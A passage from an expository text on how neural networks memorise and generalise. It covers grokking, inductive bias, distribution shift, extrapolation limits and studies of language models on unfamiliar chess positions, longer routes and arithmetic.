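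Strong evidence supports this account of how the network works. Sums of these cosine scores account for 95% of the variation in its outputs. Nanda and colleagues also found that removing the key frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

They also found that the network learns the rule gradually. It first memorises answers, then develops the trigonometric method while accuracy on unseen pairs is still low. Finally, *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, removes the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only during this last phase.

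The usual explanation, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that a memorising part and a generalising part of the network compete, and weight decay favours whichever fits the data with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights with every added example, while a rule needs weights of about the same size, so the network ends up using the rule if there is enough data. This matches Samuel's experience with computer memory. The explanation also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising after further training on far fewer examples.

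Weight decay can't be the full explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step example didn't use it. The delay also doesn't seem essential. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic.

The origin of this method matters for Sutton's argument. The training data consisted entirely of pairs of symbols with a third symbol as the target, and no example contained an angle or a cosine. Training on these targets was enough to produce a procedure that none of the examples showed. The achievement is modest, because mathematicians have known these identities for centuries and the network can handle only 113 symbols. But the network computes its correct answers to unseen pairs, rather than copying stored answers or sampling at random.

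The amount of data also matters for image generators. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) studied diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images. Models trained on small datasets mostly reproduced training images, but copies became rarer and new images more common as the datasets grew. Bigger networks needed more data before this happened. Pham classified images by their distance from the training images and from other generated images, which measures an image's novelty but not its quality.

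### Memorised errors on top of a rule

A network can also learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 40,000 sums of two numbers between 1000 and 4999, and gave 5% of the sums false answers. The model could fit the false answers only by memorising them, because every digit in them was wrong. But it had to learn addition to do well on 10,000 correct test sums, because the training data covered only 0.25% of the 16 million possible sums.

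The researchers focused on the first digit of the answer. A table of the 16 possible pairs of leading digits would give the right digit about half the time, because the lower digits produce a carry in almost exactly half of the sums. The model nearly always got it right, so it must have used the lower digits too.

By training step 4,000, the model gave the true first digit for almost all the sums that had false answers in the training data, although training had always pushed it towards the false one. It started to give the false answers only after step 5,000. By the end of training it reproduced them almost perfectly and still got nearly all the test sums right. The model learned the rule before it memorised the false answers, which is the opposite order from grokking.

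Du and colleagues then looked inside the trained model as it gave memorised false answers. In the second-to-last layer, they could read off the true first digit in about 50% of cases and the false one in about 10%. In the last layer, the false digit had completely replaced the true one. Adding the leading digits without carrying would also give the true first digit about 50% of the time, so the 50% result is good evidence that the model still does part of the ordinary calculation, but weaker evidence that it does all of it.

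One false training example was 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct sum is 7564). The most influential neuron for this error normally responds strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation for this example fell from 2.07 before the model memorised the error to 0.18 afterwards, but changed little for other sums. The model had therefore stored the false answer as a small change to its normal calculation, rather than as a separate entry in a lookup table.

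Results from a second task support the same conclusion. The model had to answer questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires identifying the mentor first. When the researchers removed the traces of the mentor from the model's internal activity, it became worse at giving correct answers and, to a lesser extent, at reproducing memorised wrong answers, even though the mentor's identity is irrelevant to the wrong ones.

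This helps explain why memorising a few errors need not ruin a rule. A memorised example may distort a model's answers only for very similar inputs, which theorists call benign overfitting. Memorising an exception, such as the penguin, can even protect a rule by keeping the exception from spoiling what the model has learned about birds in general. But these models were small and their training data had few false labels, and Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse eventually as the share of false labels rises.

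### Facts that no rule can supply

Many facts, unlike sums, don't follow a rule. Nobody can work out the name of Angela Becker's mother from the names of other people's mothers, so a learner has to store it. The learner can still generalise when it uses the stored fact, for instance by answering a newly worded question about it.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, separated the two steps. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model with about 1.5 billion weights, on invented facts with a meaningless symbol in place of the relation, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". The model went through 100 facts for each of five relations 20 times. The researchers then fine-tuned it for a single pass on half of the facts in one ordinary wording, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?".

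Accuracy on differently worded questions rose from 36% to 76%. The model could now also answer questions about the other half of the facts, which it had seen only with the symbol. On the facts about authors, even one fact in one wording was enough to reach about 75% on new wordings after eight passes. More memorising beforehand raised later accuracy on new wordings, from 35% after 3 passes through the author facts to 98% after 20.

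The model generalises here by learning that [X] means "mother" or "author", a rule that applies to facts it had learned only by rote. But the word "mother" had already appeared many times in its pretraining data, so the experiment does not show that rote learning alone produces understanding of a relation.

The results for reasoning are weaker. Wu and colleagues asked the model where a person's child had studied, which requires combining two stored facts. Accuracy was 14% when the model had not memorised the first fact beforehand, stayed at 14% after 5, 10 and 15 memorising passes, and rose to 36% after 20. When the researchers put both facts into the question, the model got 95% right. The model could evidently do the reasoning, but it often failed to combine facts it had stored separately.

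Larger models trained on ordinary text would presumably rely on stored answers most where no rule is available. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization V.s. Memorization*, tested this with the Pythia models, a family of open language models trained on a public text collection, the Pile. They counted how often related phrases from a task's questions and answers occurred together in the Pile, and measured how closely the models' output probabilities followed these counts.

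The link was strongest for factual questions. Bigger models did better on all four tasks in the study, but they followed the counts more closely only on factual questions. In translation and mathematical reasoning, they produced more novel output. Whether a single language model memorises or generalises therefore depends on the task.

### Two meanings of memorising

"Memorising" can mean that a system works by storing particular answers and retrieving them. It can also mean that a system performs well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones. A study of chess-playing language models, in the section "How models fail on unfamiliar inputs", uses this second definition. People often take evidence that a system memorises in one sense as proof that it memorises in the other.

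The candle formula shows why this is risky. It is accurate between one and three hours and absurd at fifteen, so by the performance definition it has memorised, even though it stores only the weight 2 and none of the measurements. The fine-tuned model in Wu and colleagues' experiment is the opposite case. It seems to generalise because it answers questions in wordings it has never seen, but every name in its answers comes from memory.

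Wang and colleagues' measure is similarly ambiguous. A model that has memorised its answers will follow the frequencies in its training text, but so may a model that has learned a rule and applies it better to common inputs because it trained on more of them. The correlation shows that familiarity matters but doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

Researchers need other evidence to establish the mechanism. They can count the possible inputs, as with ten-digit sums, or look inside the network and change parts of it, as Nanda and Du and their colleagues did. The second method has produced detailed results mainly for small networks on artificial tasks. For large commercial models, most of the evidence is about performance, and a sharp drop in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs could mean either that the model stored answers or that it learned a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers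 on the training distribution for reasons that do not hold outside it.

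## Why training data leave behaviour elsewhere undetermined

A network can end up with a shortcut because training examples exclude only the rules that contradict them. The psychologist Gary Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gives a small example. A learner receives the pairs 2 → 2, 4 → 4, 6 → 6 and 8 → 8, and then has to give an output for 7. Most people would answer 7, because they assume that the rule is to copy the input. But the four pairs fit another rule equally well: copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones. That rule gives 6. The pairs also fit

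y = x + c(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 6)(x − 8)

for every value of c, because the added part is zero at all four training inputs. At x = 7 the formula becomes y = 7 − 15c, which can be any number at all. With c = 0.2 the answer is 4, and with c = −1 it is 22.

More even numbers would not settle the question, and an example with 7 in it would still leave the answer for 9 undetermined. Any learner that gives an answer must therefore have an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. The candle formula has a very strong bias because, with a single weight, it can only express rules in which the shortening is proportional to the time. The rule "2 centimetres per hour until the candle is gone" fits the three measurements perfectly, but no value of the weight produces it. A large network can express a very wide range of rules, so its bias comes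 more subtly from how its layers are arranged, which weights it starts from, how gradient descent moves them, and settings such as weight decay.

### How inputs and answers can shift

Inductive bias matters most when a model's inputs come from a different distribution than its training data. For example, a company might train a spam filter on its current users' email and then give it to a new user.

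The new user may get the same kinds of email in different proportions. If the filter is right about 99% of personal messages and 50% of newsletters, and newsletters make up 5% of the training email, its accuracy on that email is 96.6%. For someone whose email is half newsletters, accuracy drops to 74.5%, even though neither the filter nor the right answers have changed.

The new user may also get messages unlike any in the training data, such as messages in Finnish. No training example directly constrains how the filter classifies these messages, so the classification depends on the filter's inductive bias.

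Finally, the correct label for the same message may change from one user to another. A wine merchant may want the wine offers that everyone else marks as spam. A perfect rule for the old users is then wrong for the new one, and no inductive bias can fix this unless the input shows whose email it is.

In the first two cases, the inputs change but the probability of each answer to a given input stays the same, which researchers call *covariate shift*. Tian (2024) calls the wine merchant's case *posterior drift* in *Lecture 2*.

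### Inside and outside the training data

*Interpolation* usually means predicting between known points, and *extrapolation* means predicting beyond them. For the candle, 2.5 hours is interpolation and 15 hours is extrapolation. A popular criticism of neural networks is that they can only interpolate. The forum post *The Extrapolation Problem* argues that today's networks fail outside the region their data cover, and that more data only makes that region bigger.

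The meaning of "between" is clear when each input is one number. For inputs made of many numbers, such as photographs, researchers often count a new input as between the training points if it lies in their *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of those points. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new inputs almost never fall inside this hull. They cite a theorem about N training points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull tends to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100 this threshold is about 11 trillion points, and at d = 200 it is about 6 × 10²⁷.

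This is because a point inside the hull can't lie beyond all the training examples in any direction, and high-dimensional spaces have many directions. With 1,000 training examples and one measurement, a new example has only a 0.2% chance of being above or below all the others. With 1,000 independent measurements, it has about a 14% chance of staying within the known range on all of them. To be in the hull, it must also stay within range on every weighted combination of the measurements, which is far less likely.

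Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that a trained network computes for each image in ImageNet and selected some of them at random. With 10 of these numbers, 90% of test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 20, the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

The slogan is therefore false if "interpolate" means staying inside the hull, because image networks classify most test photographs correctly even though almost all of these photographs are outside it. Being outside the hull is also very weak evidence that an input is unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even when the distribution does not change.

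Defenders of the slogan can reply that the hull is the wrong test. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull, but only a limited distance away. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer to 8 or even 4, with almost no loss of accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images were inside the hull.

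Compression can be misleading because it can put a point between others that did not originally surround it. For example, no corner of a cube lies between the other corners, but in a flat drawing of the cube some corners can appear inside the outline. Still, Bonnasse-Gahot's compression kept the information the network needed to classify the images. He also found that closeness to training examples predicted correct answers better than being in their convex hull did.

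Networks may be most reliable near their training examples, with distance measured by the features they have learned. This is plausible for image classifiers and more defensible than the slogan that networks cannot go beyond their data, but it is a much weaker claim. Being near or between training points also does not determine the right answer. For example, 7 lies between 6 and 8, but it is odd and they are even.

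### A network that copies only even numbers

Marcus tested the copying rule on small networks. The input was a ten-digit binary number, with one input unit per digit, and the target was the same number. Even binary numbers end in 0 and odd ones in 1. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned to copy them, but a network trained only on the even numbers didn't copy the odd ones. Given ten ones, it produced nine ones and a 0, which is 1 less than the input, as in the rule that turns 7 into 6. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help.

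The update rule explains why. Backpropagation changes a weight by

change = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit.

For a weight leading to an output unit, the error signal is

(target − output) × output × (1 − output).

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the target is 0 and the output is 0.6. If the sending unit has an activation of 1, the weight changes by 0.5 × (−0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = −0.072, but if the activation is 0, the weight doesn't change, however large the error. The last input unit is 0 for every even number, so the weights leading from it keep their random starting values if the network is trained only on even numbers.

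The last output unit has a related problem. Its target is always 0, so training pushes it towards 0 for every input. The other nine output units learn to copy their digits, but this doesn't help the tenth, because their targets and errors do not appear in its formula.

Marcus uses the term *training space* for all inputs whose individual feature values occurred in training. If every training number ended in 0, a number ending in 1 is outside it. He argues that networks of this type can't extend a universal rule such as "copy the input" beyond the training space, as people easily do. More examples of the same kind would not help. A network that learned to complete "a rose is a" and similar phrases for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. Marcus doesn't call the network's answer in the number example a mistake. Predicting a final 0 is reasonable because the last digit was never 1 in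 training, though people would answer differently.

This is a limit on what the network learns, since weights that copy all the numbers exist. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) similarly proves that fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, cannot learn to tell unseen symbols apart, although suitable weights exist. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can learn such tasks from enough data. Marcus's argument therefore applies to certain designs, not to learning from examples in general.

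For binary numbers, an even simpler change is enough, which is to use the same weights for all ten digits. The network then learns from the first nine digits to turn 0 into 0 and 1 into 1, so it copies the tenth correctly too. But copying the tenth digit would be wrong if the intended rule were to round down to an even number.

### A curve that continues as a straight line

Many networks are made of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With one input and one output, such a network has a graph made of straight pieces. A network trained on x² for x between −2 and 2 can follow the curve closely with many short pieces. For example, if the pieces join points on the curve whose x values are 0.1 apart, the error is never more than 0.0025.

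After the last bend, the final piece continues forever. The slope of x² at x = 2 is 4, so at x = 5 the network predicts about

4 + 4 × (5 − 2) = 16,

although 5² is 25. At x = 10 it predicts about 36 instead of 100. As with the candle, tests within the training range would not reveal this.

Every ReLU network has a finite number of bends, so its predictions must eventually follow a straight line, but the last bend could be far outside the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that when extremely wide two-layer networks are trained, their predictions quickly approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the predictions were almost perfectly straight just beyond the training range.

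Networks don't always continue in this way. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* finds that when inputs consist of many numbers, predictions tend towards a constant as the inputs differ more from the training data. This constant is often close to the best guess possible without looking at the input.

### When the bias matches the task

A network can also extrapolate correctly. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with units that square their input, a two-layer network learned quadratic functions and continued them correctly outside the training range. A four-layer network did not extrapolate correctly, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. A network's inductive bias sometimes has to match the task quite exactly.

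Finding the shortest route through a road network is a more practical example. A standard algorithm gives each junction a distance from the start and updates it by taking the smallest value of

(distance to a neighbouring junction) + (length of the road from there).

If a place has two neighbours that are 3 and 5 kilometres from the start, and the roads connecting it to them are 4 and 1 kilometres long, its shortest distance from the start is min(3 + 4, 5 + 1) = 6 kilometres. Xu and colleagues used a neural network with the "smallest value" step built in, so it only had to learn the addition, which is a straight-line rule. This model worked on larger road networks and longer roads than those in training. A version that summed over the neighbours also had to learn the "smallest value" step, and it extrapolated poorly.

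Changing the input can have the same effect. The researchers trained a network to predict how objects move under gravity and gave it a precomputed term for the pull between each pair of objects. The term added no information, but it made the rest of the calculation nearly linear, and the network did better on unfamiliar masses and distances.

Networks need suitable training data to extrapolate even a linear rule. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate such rules well if the training inputs vary in all directions, but much worse if one feature never changes or some features are always positive. A collection of photographs that shows camels only in deserts has a similar gap, because it has no examples of camels in other settings.

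In these examples, people who knew the task supplied the bias. Commenters on *The Extrapolation Problem* suggest that a network could instead learn a good bias in pretraining. This is plausible for language models, since their training text contains many kinds of patterns and examples of how people continue them. But pretraining doesn't always help. Marcus trained a network first to copy all binary numbers, including odd ones, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers. It still failed to reverse the odd ones.

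Successful extrapolation also challenges the premise that whatever is good in a supervised learner's output comes from its examples. Values of x² between −2 and 2 don't imply that the value at 5 is 25, because many other curves fit them too. A network that correctly outputs 25 does so because of both the examples and a suitable bias. Sutton could fairly reply that the people who chose the bias deserve part of the credit.

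### A bound on error after a shift

Learning theory can limit how much accuracy a shift costs. Let H be a family of yes-or-no rules, S the training distribution and T the new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every rule h in H satisfies

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

In words, the error rate after the shift is at most the error rate before it, plus a measure of how much the inputs have changed, plus a measure of how badly even the best single rule does on both distributions together. More precisely,

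d(S, T) = 2 × the largest value of |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)| over all pairs of rules h₁, h₂ in H,

λ = the smallest value of error_S(h) + error_T(h) over all rules h in H.

If the training error is 2%, ½d is 10% and λ is 3%, the error in the new domain is at most 15%. Researchers can estimate d from inputs without answers (with a margin for sampling error), but λ depends on the right answers there.

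The bound guarantees nothing if the right-hand side is 1 or more. This happens, for example, when H contains two rules that always agree on the training inputs and always disagree on the new ones, because ½d is then 1. "Copy the last digit" and "always answer 0" are two such rules if the training numbers are even and the new ones odd. The bound can also be useless because λ is large, as it may be for the wine merchant, whose wishes conflict with those of the old users. A model can still succeed when the bound is useless. For example, the network that shares its weights across all ten digits copies odd numbers perfectly.

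*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that similarity between training and test inputs doesn't guarantee good performance on the test inputs. For example, training and test points could alternate along a line, very close together, with the answer 0 at every training point and 1 at every test point. The two sets of inputs look almost the same, and the right answer at each point never changes, but a learner that answers 0 everywhere is perfect in training and wrong on every test point. No algorithm can reliably avoid such failures without further assumptions or some answers from the test domain.

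In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) conclude that developers should aim for *exact learning* rather than good average performance in tasks that require reasoning. The goal of exact learning is to be right on every valid input. They accept that this is impossible when only examples define the right answer, as in labelling photographs. In arithmetic, by contrast, the rules determine the answer to every well-formed question, however unfamiliar.

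### Shortcuts and isolated subtasks

A learner that can represent the right rule may still learn a shortcut. Theorists often model inductive bias as a preference for the shortest rule that fits the data, with length measured in bits. If a rule of L bits fits n examples drawn independently from the training distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on that distribution is at most

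(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples therefore has an error rate of at most about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. For a 500-bit shortcut that fits the same examples, the limit is 0.35%. Neither limit applies to inputs from another distribution.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than the intended one. Suppose the task is to recognise strings with some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two can be shorter than one that compares the numbers of zeros and ones, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

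They then trained small transformers in two ways to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Here double(2) is 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is reduced to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes every step in one growing text, with access to all of it. A *recursive model*, as described in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), opens a separate context for each subtask and passes back only the answer. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) uses a related method, in which software around a model stores a long prompt as a variable and lets the model call itself on parts of it.

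Yang and colleagues proved that a model that sees the full text can represent the recursive rule with only slightly more layers and a constant factor more weights. In their experiments, both models became almost perfect on the training distribution, given enough data. They differed when the written-out calculation was longer than the training limit of 595 tokens:

| Length of the calculation, relative to the limit | Accuracy with full chain of thought | Accuracy with isolated subtasks |
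|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Guessing one of the ten digits at random would be right about 10% of the time.

The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data to test whether they could cause such failures. In one experiment, an intermediate value deep in the calculation always equalled the final answer in training but not in the test. The chain-of-thought model scored 100% on the training distribution but 7% on the test, where it gave the intermediate value as its answer 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to this value when it produced the final answer, scored 87.3% on the test. Across six experiments of this kind, the chain-of-thought model scored at most 15% on the test and the recursive model at least 86%.

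Yang and colleagues also proved that such failures can affect subtasks from the model's own training data. If the rule learned for the full text is shorter than any rule that fits the subtasks alone, the model must get at least one subtask wrong when it appears by itself. If the model got them all right, the learned rule would fit the subtasks too, so it could not be shorter than every rule that does.

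In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton advised researchers to rely on general methods instead of building in human knowledge. Yang and colleagues find that this advice works when test inputs resemble the training data but can fail outside the training distribution, where the more general learner has more shortcuts available.

Isolating subtasks is itself an inductive bias that suits some tasks better than others. It works for arithmetic because the value of double(2) doesn't depend on the surrounding expression, but hiding the earlier sentences of a story could make it impossible to tell who "she" is. The training data in these experiments also marked where each subtask began and ended, so the model did not have to work out how to divide a new kind of problem. The guarantee covers only subtasks that occurred in training. In the longest calculations, some subtasks were longer than any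 the recursive model had trained on, and its accuracy fell too.

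## How models fail on unfamiliar inputs

Theory doesn't settle how often language models go wrong on inputs unlike their training data, or what their errors look like. Experiments can help, but unfamiliar problems are often harder too. A pupil who has practised two-digit sums may get ten-digit sums wrong because they are unfamiliar or just because they take more work. A good study therefore varies how familiar an input is while keeping its difficulty as constant as possible.

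### Chess positions that no game would produce

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should make legal moves even on a very strange board. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked several language models for the best move in 1,500 positions. Of these, 500 were familiar positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The researchers made 500 "near" positions by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position and keeping the result if it was not in the database. They made the last 500 by placing the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares and discarding illegal positions.

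The models received each position as a line of text and had to reply with one move and a short reason, without using tools. The table shows how often the move was illegal.

| Model and reasoning setting | Familiar positions | Near positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
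| GPT-5, moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

Each model gave its move in two notations. The GPT-5 figures are for the notation that names the start and target squares, and the other figures are for standard chess notation.

Pleiss and colleagues also used the chess program Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that score. Gemini's average loss was 14 on familiar positions and 729 on random ones, and Claude's was 35 and 830. Even when they counted only legal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did no better on random positions than a program that picks legal moves at random.

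Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to moderate reduced its average loss across all positions by 72%. It still lost 299 hundredths of a pawn per move on random positions, about the value of a bishop, compared with 12 on familiar ones. The difference between the two shrank from roughly 795 to 287 hundredths of a pawn, but the ratio grew from about 16 to about 25.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that chains of thought mainly amplify memorisation, because 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 23% on familiar positions but by only 4% on random ones. This is weak evidence because GPT-5 wrote about five times as many tokens on random positions, which automatically lowers the reduction per token. The total reductions were much closer, at 77% on familiar positions and 65% on random ones.

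They also conclude that progress is slowing, because the share of illegal moves across all positions fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 41% for GPT-4o, then only to 34% for GPT-5. But this comparison uses GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. Switching to moderate reasoning cut its share of illegal moves on random positions by about 53 percentage points, a larger drop than either new generation produced.

Some of the illegal moves may be due to check rather than unfamiliarity. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must respond to it immediately, which makes many otherwise legal moves illegal. Depending on the model, positions in check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on random boards. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the random positions where it was in check and in hardly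 any of the others. But check does not explain all of the illegal moves, because even when not in check, every model made more of them on random boards than on near ones. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 33% to 52%.

The limit on answer length also contributed. Pleiss and colleagues limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on random positions reached that limit. All 200 began with written reasoning, although the prompt asked only for the move and a short reason in a fixed format. They counted any answer without a usable move as illegal. Excluding the cut-off answers lowers Claude's illegal-move rate on random positions from 72% to 54%. This is still far above 2%, but the drop suggests that too little space for reasoning caused part of the problem.

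The three sets were probably not equally hard either. Even Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that learned by playing against itself, had average losses ranging from 4 to 54 across them. Differences in difficulty affect the quality of moves much more than whether they are legal.

Nobody has tested people on these positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices and experts had to spot a check in an unfamiliar notation, and both groups made errors in fewer than 1% of cases. That task is much easier than reconstructing a whole board from a line of text. People who had to name a move immediately, without drawing the board, might also make many illegal moves.

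The study is good evidence that these models did not apply the rules of chess equally well everywhere when they answered quickly. It is weaker evidence that they could not, since GPT-5 mostly did when it had more time. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, for which the percentages may be quite different.

### Routes longer than any in training

*Length generalisation* means solving problems that need more steps than any problem in training. A common guess is that models fail at this only because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without error 82% of the time and 40 steps only 67% of the time, even though its accuracy on each step is unchanged.

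Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this guess with routes on maps in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*. They trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. In pretraining, the models saw ten million random walks through all the maps, including those used in later tests, and learned which places are next to each other. After pretraining, every route the models produced followed existing roads, but none was the shortest.

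The researchers then fine-tuned the models on shortest routes of up to 20 steps on a single map with 2,000 places. Given a start and a destination, a model had to write the directions (north, south, east or west) without intermediate reasoning.

The models then found the shortest route more than 90% of the time on other maps, as long as the route was no longer than those in training. They had learned the roads of these maps in pretraining, but had not been trained on any shortest routes there. This is further evidence that a supervised learner can produce correct answers that were not in its training examples.

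Success fell to 77% on longer routes of 21 to 30 steps and to 53% on routes of 31 to 40 steps. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts short enough to be within the training range and asked the model for each part separately.

| | 21 to 30 steps | 31 to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A single part is correct | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both parts are correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
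| The whole route is correct, if both parts are | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| The whole route is correct, in all cases | 77.4% | 53.0% |

The second row is almost exactly the square of the first (0.92² = 0.846), as expected if errors in the two parts were independent. Accumulating errors therefore explain a small part of the decline, from 84.6% to 79.6%. The third row falls much more. When the model could solve both parts of one of the longest routes, it failed on the whole route about 41% of the time. Tong and colleagues call this *recursive instability*: the model has a rule that works over short distances but can't keep applying it reliably.

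The comparison is slightly unfair because asking for the two parts separately reveals a place on the shortest route. Someone who knows that the best way from Paris to Rome goes through Milan has already solved part of the problem. This hint could also help more on longer routes, so the table may overstate how much of the failure comes from joining the parts.

Further tests suggest that the models may have learned to move to a neighbouring place that is closer to the destination. Tong and colleagues trained a second, very small network to predict the remaining distance to the destination from a model's internal activity. On a map it had not trained on, this second network chose the right one of ten distance ranges 86% of the time. The rule works on any map, but only if the model can estimate the distance. In fine-tuning the distance was never more than 20, so a model could succeed there without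 being able to represent a distance of 35. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers didn't test it directly.

More training data helped most when the added routes were slightly longer than the ones being tested. Adding routes of 32 or 34 steps raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%, even when they made up only about 1% of the training data. Adding routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 steps made the results worse. The extra examples seem to have moved the limit of the model's rule instead of removing it.

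Variety in the training data mattered most for success on new maps. Given the same small amount of data, models trained on one route for each of many pairs of places succeeded 94% of the time, while models trained on up to 32 routes for each of fewer pairs succeeded 82% of the time. Success also depended on how many of the map's places appeared in the training questions. When only 4% of them did, success never rose above 29%, however many combinations of those places the researchers included.

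The same pattern appeared when Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a pretrained language model with about 7 billion weights, on roughly 1,000 math word problems about profit and loss. Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many types of calculation as possible, but only to 72% when the researchers used fewer problems with ten solutions each.

#### Reward, repeated attempts and written steps

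Reinforcement learning did not solve the problem of longer routes. Tong and colleagues took a partly fine-tuned model and rewarded it whenever it produced a shortest route. Its results stayed stable over many passes through the data, whereas continued supervised training eventually made them worse. But the models trained with rewards never did better than the best supervised one on new maps or longer routes, and they made nearly the same kinds of errors.

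Generating ten routes and keeping the shortest improved the success rate at every length, but success still declined with length in much the same way. Reward-trained models given ten attempts did only about as well as supervised models given one. Tong and colleagues suspect that training with reward narrowed the range of routes the models tried.

These results don't show that reward is generally useless for length generalisation, because the reward training used the same short routes as the fine-tuning, and no model was rewarded for a long one. The researchers also note that reward should help most when good answers are hard to produce but easy to check, whereas an ordinary algorithm can produce a shortest route about as easily as it can check one. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that, for models that read images of real maps, reinforcement learning did better than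 supervised fine-tuning on routes of more than ten steps, where fine-tuning brought only limited improvements.

A more serious objection is that the models had to answer without any intermediate steps. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) studied a similar task that allowed such steps, in which a model had to guide a player across a grid to a treasure without falling into a lake. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with about 7 billion weights on 1,000 maps, from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 squares, and tested it on maps of up to 10 × 10. In the hardest tests, the treasure was at least six rows or columns away from the player, farther than any training map allowed.

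Neither a model that learned to give only the moves nor one that described each choice in words generalised to these larger maps and distances. But a model that also wrote down the new coordinates of the player, the treasure and the lakes after each move reached 92% on larger maps with random starting points. When the training data included several solutions for each map, the best results were 91% on larger maps with distant treasures and 85% in the hardest distance test on maps of a fixed size.

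This was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so models that learn from examples don't inevitably fail on longer routes. The coordinates probably help because the next move depends only on the current situation. If the model writes out that situation after every move, choosing the thirtieth move is much like choosing the third. Isolating subtasks helped Yang and colleagues' recursive model with long calculations for a similar reason.

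The two studies are not directly comparable, since Neuhaus and colleagues accepted any safe route and put the whole map in the prompt. Their models' accuracy dropped sharply on maps where even the shortest route needed many turns, and largely recovered only after more fine-tuning on such maps. Models that write out their steps can therefore go well beyond the lengths in their training data, but they may still fail when the problem is unfamiliar in another way.

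### A family puzzle with different numbers

Models also fail on some ordinary problems that require no extra steps. For example, if Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does each brother have? Each brother has Alice's six sisters plus Alice herself, so the answer is seven. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is always M + 1, regardless of the number of brothers.

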